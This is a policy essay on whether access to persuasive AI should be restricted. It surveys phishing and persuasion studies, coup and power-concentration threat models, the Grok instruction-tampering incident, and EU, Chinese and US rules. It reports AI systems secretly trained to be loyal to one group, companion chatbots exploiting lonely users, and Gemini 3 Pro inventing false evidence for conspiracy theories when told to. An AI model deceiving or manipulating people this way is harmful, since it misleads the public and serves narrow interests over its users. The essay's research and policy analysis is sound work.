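Access restrictions make most sense for harms that don't shrink when rivals have the same tool. Fraud is the clearest example, because a second fraudster with the tool does nothing to protect the first one's victim. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked the link in phishing emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts had the same click rate, and generic ones got 12%. AI needs far less time per victim than an expert does, so it will probably lead to many more expert-quality attacks.

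Some people are also at greater risk than average effects show. Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and compared people's belief in a theory after an AI argued for it with their belief after an AI argued against it. They estimated a gap of 39 points for the most easily moved quarter of people and 18 points for the least easily moved quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction. A manipulator who can hold enough conversations can look for easily moved people and ignore the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues worry particularly about chatbots marketed as friends or lovers, which learn a lot about lonely customers and could use it against them.

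When few organizations hold persuasive AI, investigators also know where to look for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could report on covert influence campaigns only because the campaigns ran on their services.

These are good reasons to want control, but restricting models would achieve less than they suggest. A small open-weight model can already be quite persuasive, and a fraudster needs only one that is good enough. Banks that delay suspicious transfers and platforms that remove fake accounts can interrupt a fraud whichever model wrote the messages.

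### The case against few holders

In *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), the philosopher Robin McKenna argues that persuasive AI would be worrying even if it were no more persuasive than people and used only honest arguments. He compares it to the sophists, teachers of argument in ancient Greece whose name now suggests people who will argue any side for money. Nobody can think of every consideration on a difficult question, so people depend on others to supply arguments, which McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". A few companies that can produce arguments in enormous quantities could decide which ones most people encounter.

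Fact-checking would not solve this problem. If the public heard twenty accurate arguments for a policy and only one against it, it could still be badly informed. The companies could also mislead the public without meaning to, by promoting views they wrongly believed were true.

McKenna assumes that very few companies can build persuasive AI, which is less true now that developers release good models for free. A chatbot can also expose people to more arguments, because anyone can ask it for the best case against their own view. The danger is greater when nobody has asked for an argument, such as when a chatbot's news summary includes some facts and omits others.

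#### Seizing power and drifting into it

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the more drastic possibility that AI could help a leader or small group seize a country. Anyone attempting this has always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them might not. The paper warns about systems that openly obey one leader, systems that someone has trained to be secretly loyal, and small groups with exclusive access to the best capabilities, which include persuasion, planning, hacking and weapons design. Restricting access makes such exclusive access more likely because it is meant to limit who has these capabilities.

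Hadshar describes slower routes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025). People might come to depend on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, perhaps without anyone intending it. A powerful group could also target each member of the US Congress with tailored arguments and offers of help with re-election. She says it is unclear how well this would work, since people may already be good at resisting persuasion.

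In an interview with Qureshi, she added that elections could continue but matter less, for example if parties used biased AI systems to choose their candidates. She thinks narrower groups such as journalists and judges may be a more important check on power than the public as a whole. If so, average effects on survey participants are a poor measure of the danger, because a campaign might need to persuade only a few dozen people.

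Most of this is speculation about much more capable systems, but someone has already changed what a chatbot tells the public, in a small and clumsy way. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated things. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. One insider could apparently alter what a very large audience heard. People noticed within hours because the change was so crude, but a slight bias in its answers about a tax bill could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

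### Whether several holders would be enough

People who favour restriction can answer that "few" doesn't have to mean one. If three equal companies each promoted a different view, each would have a third of the influence. Hadshar prefers several competing developers to a single national project. She told Qureshi that she liked the model of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Under that model, an international body would hire competing companies.

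However, having several companies with persuasive AI protects the public only on matters where those companies disagree. They might argue about each other's products but all oppose a tax on data centres. They may also answer to the same government, which can put pressure on all of them at once. Competition between assistants also does little to protect someone who uses only one.

Outside auditors could help by putting the same political questions to an assistant thousands of times, comparing the answers with the developer's published instructions and looking for signs of secret loyalties. After the Grok incident, xAI said it would publish the chatbot's instructions, which lets outsiders check part of its behaviour. But instructions don't show what a developer trained into the weights. Auditors would also need access to the model that customers use, since a test version may differ from it,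 and freedom to publish their results.

The government is the hardest holder of persuasive AI to control, because it writes the rules for the others. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's, so that they can check what the executive tells them. She also warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials.

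Governments can influence what models say without owning them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but a company may prefer to adjust one model for all its customers. Officials also decide which answers count as neutral, which is a problem even though few people object to neutrality in principle.

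80,000 Hours acknowledges that concentrating AI in a few hands could make catastrophic misuse much less likely. That is a serious argument for restricting capabilities such as designing a biological weapon, but a much weaker one for restricting persuasive AI, because one of the outcomes people fear is that a single actor will control it.

### Why persuasion is hard to separate from helpfulness

Stopping a model from persuading people is much harder for a company than stopping it from answering questions about growing a virus, because a model persuades largely by knowing things and explaining them clearly.

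Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested what makes AI persuasive by removing possible causes one at a time. Each of their 2,193 participants believed a conspiracy theory. An AI argued against that theory with everyone except a comparison group, which discussed something else. Halving the length of the AI's replies made little difference, and neither did replacing the conversation with a single tailored message. The AI was about as persuasive when told to inform people without trying to persuade them. The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or arguments.

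A developer who wanted to remove a model's ability to persuade would therefore have to make it worse at giving relevant facts. Flattery and false claims are easier to remove, and training a model to avoid them would also make it a better assistant. But the model could still persuade people by telling them things they didn't know.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes points out that persuasion also suits current training methods, because feedback is quick and plentiful. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. She is also wary of the obvious remedy, training models to be truthful. Someone has to decide what counts as true, so even a careful effort could lock in its makers' mistakes.

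#### Licensing speakers

Most persuasion is lawful, and democracies give much of it special protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. American governments can punish fraud and defamation, but they can't ban a statement just because it is false.

A vetted access programme like those for hacking and biology would be poorly suited to persuasive AI. A company can ask a security tester for a certificate and a client's permission, but for persuasion it would have to decide which parties, churches and campaign groups could use the best model. If a government made that decision, the party in power would control its opponents' access.

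McKenna raises a related problem with any rule that permits only good persuasion. Suppose health officials use AI to encourage people to take a new vaccine. Whether people see this as useful information or manipulation by the state will depend on whether they think the vaccine is safe, so the argument about the vaccine becomes an argument about the AI too. A rule against impersonating a doctor avoids much of this, because people can agree that someone broke it without agreeing about vaccines.

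### Rules on use

Laws on manipulation mostly regulate what people do with AI and don't restrict access to the models. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

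These conditions exclude ordinary advertising and honest argument from the ban, but they also make the ban hard to enforce against systems that have small effects on many people. If a chatbot moved a million voters by two points each, prosecutors would struggle to name anyone who had suffered significant harm. The Act exempts systems that governments use solely for military or national security purposes, so it does not cover the uses where a state might be most tempted to manipulate people. It places extra duties on systems meant to influence how people vote, but those duties do not yet apply.

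China regulates companions more directly. Its rules on AI services that imitate human personality and emotional connection took effect in July 2026. The regulators' December 2025 draft barred companies from manipulating users emotionally or aiming to make them dependent, and required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. This addresses the long relationships that Barnes worried about, which the European ban covers only when manipulation and harm can be shown. But the draft also prohibited rumours and content that endangers national security. The Chinese state decides what counts as either, so rules that protect lonely users from companies can also strengthen the government's control over what those users hear.

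#### Disclosure

Many laws require only honesty about who is speaking. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to influence a vote or a sale while misleading the listener about whether it is human. The European Union now requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

Disclosure doesn't seem to make AI much less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, the AI was about as persuasive when participants were told beforehand that it would try to change their minds. Requiring disclosure is still worthwhile because it is easy to do and lets people refuse the conversation. Naming whoever paid for the message would probably be more useful, since voters could then discount it and journalists could investigate the sponsor.

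Even disclosure rules can reduce legitimate speech. When detailed European rules on labelling political advertisements took effect in October 2025, Google and Meta stopped selling such advertisements in the European Union rather than comply. Large parties can find other ways to reach voters more easily than new parties can.

#### What the developers promise

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework listed persuasion among four risks to measure before a release, and barred the company from releasing a model that still scored "high" on any of them after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, so a high persuasion score would no longer block a release. It said it would instead limit how people use its models, through rules that include a ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and would investigate misuse.

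OpenAI's change is easier to defend than it seemed at the time, because model size matters little for persuasion and the ability is hard to separate from ordinary helpfulness. But rules for users work only if the company can detect violations, and they don't bind the company itself. OpenAI also gave up its commitment to hold back any model that proved far more persuasive than expected.

Google DeepMind moved the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The threshold covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. A company can hardly measure that in advance, and the threshold doesn't specify how far beliefs must shift or how many people must be affected. It does commit the company to keep checking its models for this ability.

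Formal thresholds are a poor guide to how a model behaves from day to day. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88% of conversations, and 89% of the claims it made for the theories were false. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, but its GPT-5.2 was the hardest of the four to misuse in this way. It complied in only 21% of conversations, usually argued against the theory instead, and lowered belief in it by 14 points. A developer can make a model much less likely to deceive people without limiting who may use it, although anyone with the weights of an open model could try to reverse that.

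Rules for users also have to allow ordinary politics. In 2025 Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower one on deception, disrupting elections and targeting voters. The narrower ban seems better. OpenAI's broader ban is simpler to enforce, but it stops a candidate for a town council from getting help with a leaflet, while a well-funded campaign can hire writers or run an open-weight model.

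Wide access to AI with a general ability to persuade, under rules against fraud, impersonation and hidden sponsorship, seems safer than a short list of approved holders. Restrictions are easier to justify for models trained specifically to change people's minds, and for the records of conversations used to train them, because ordinary users would lose little. The case for stricter limits would be much stronger if experiments found a model that could change most people's important beliefs in one conversation, and if those changes lasted and no correction could undo them. Keeping such a model from the public would be reasonable, but leaving it with a government or a company would be dangerous for the same reasons.
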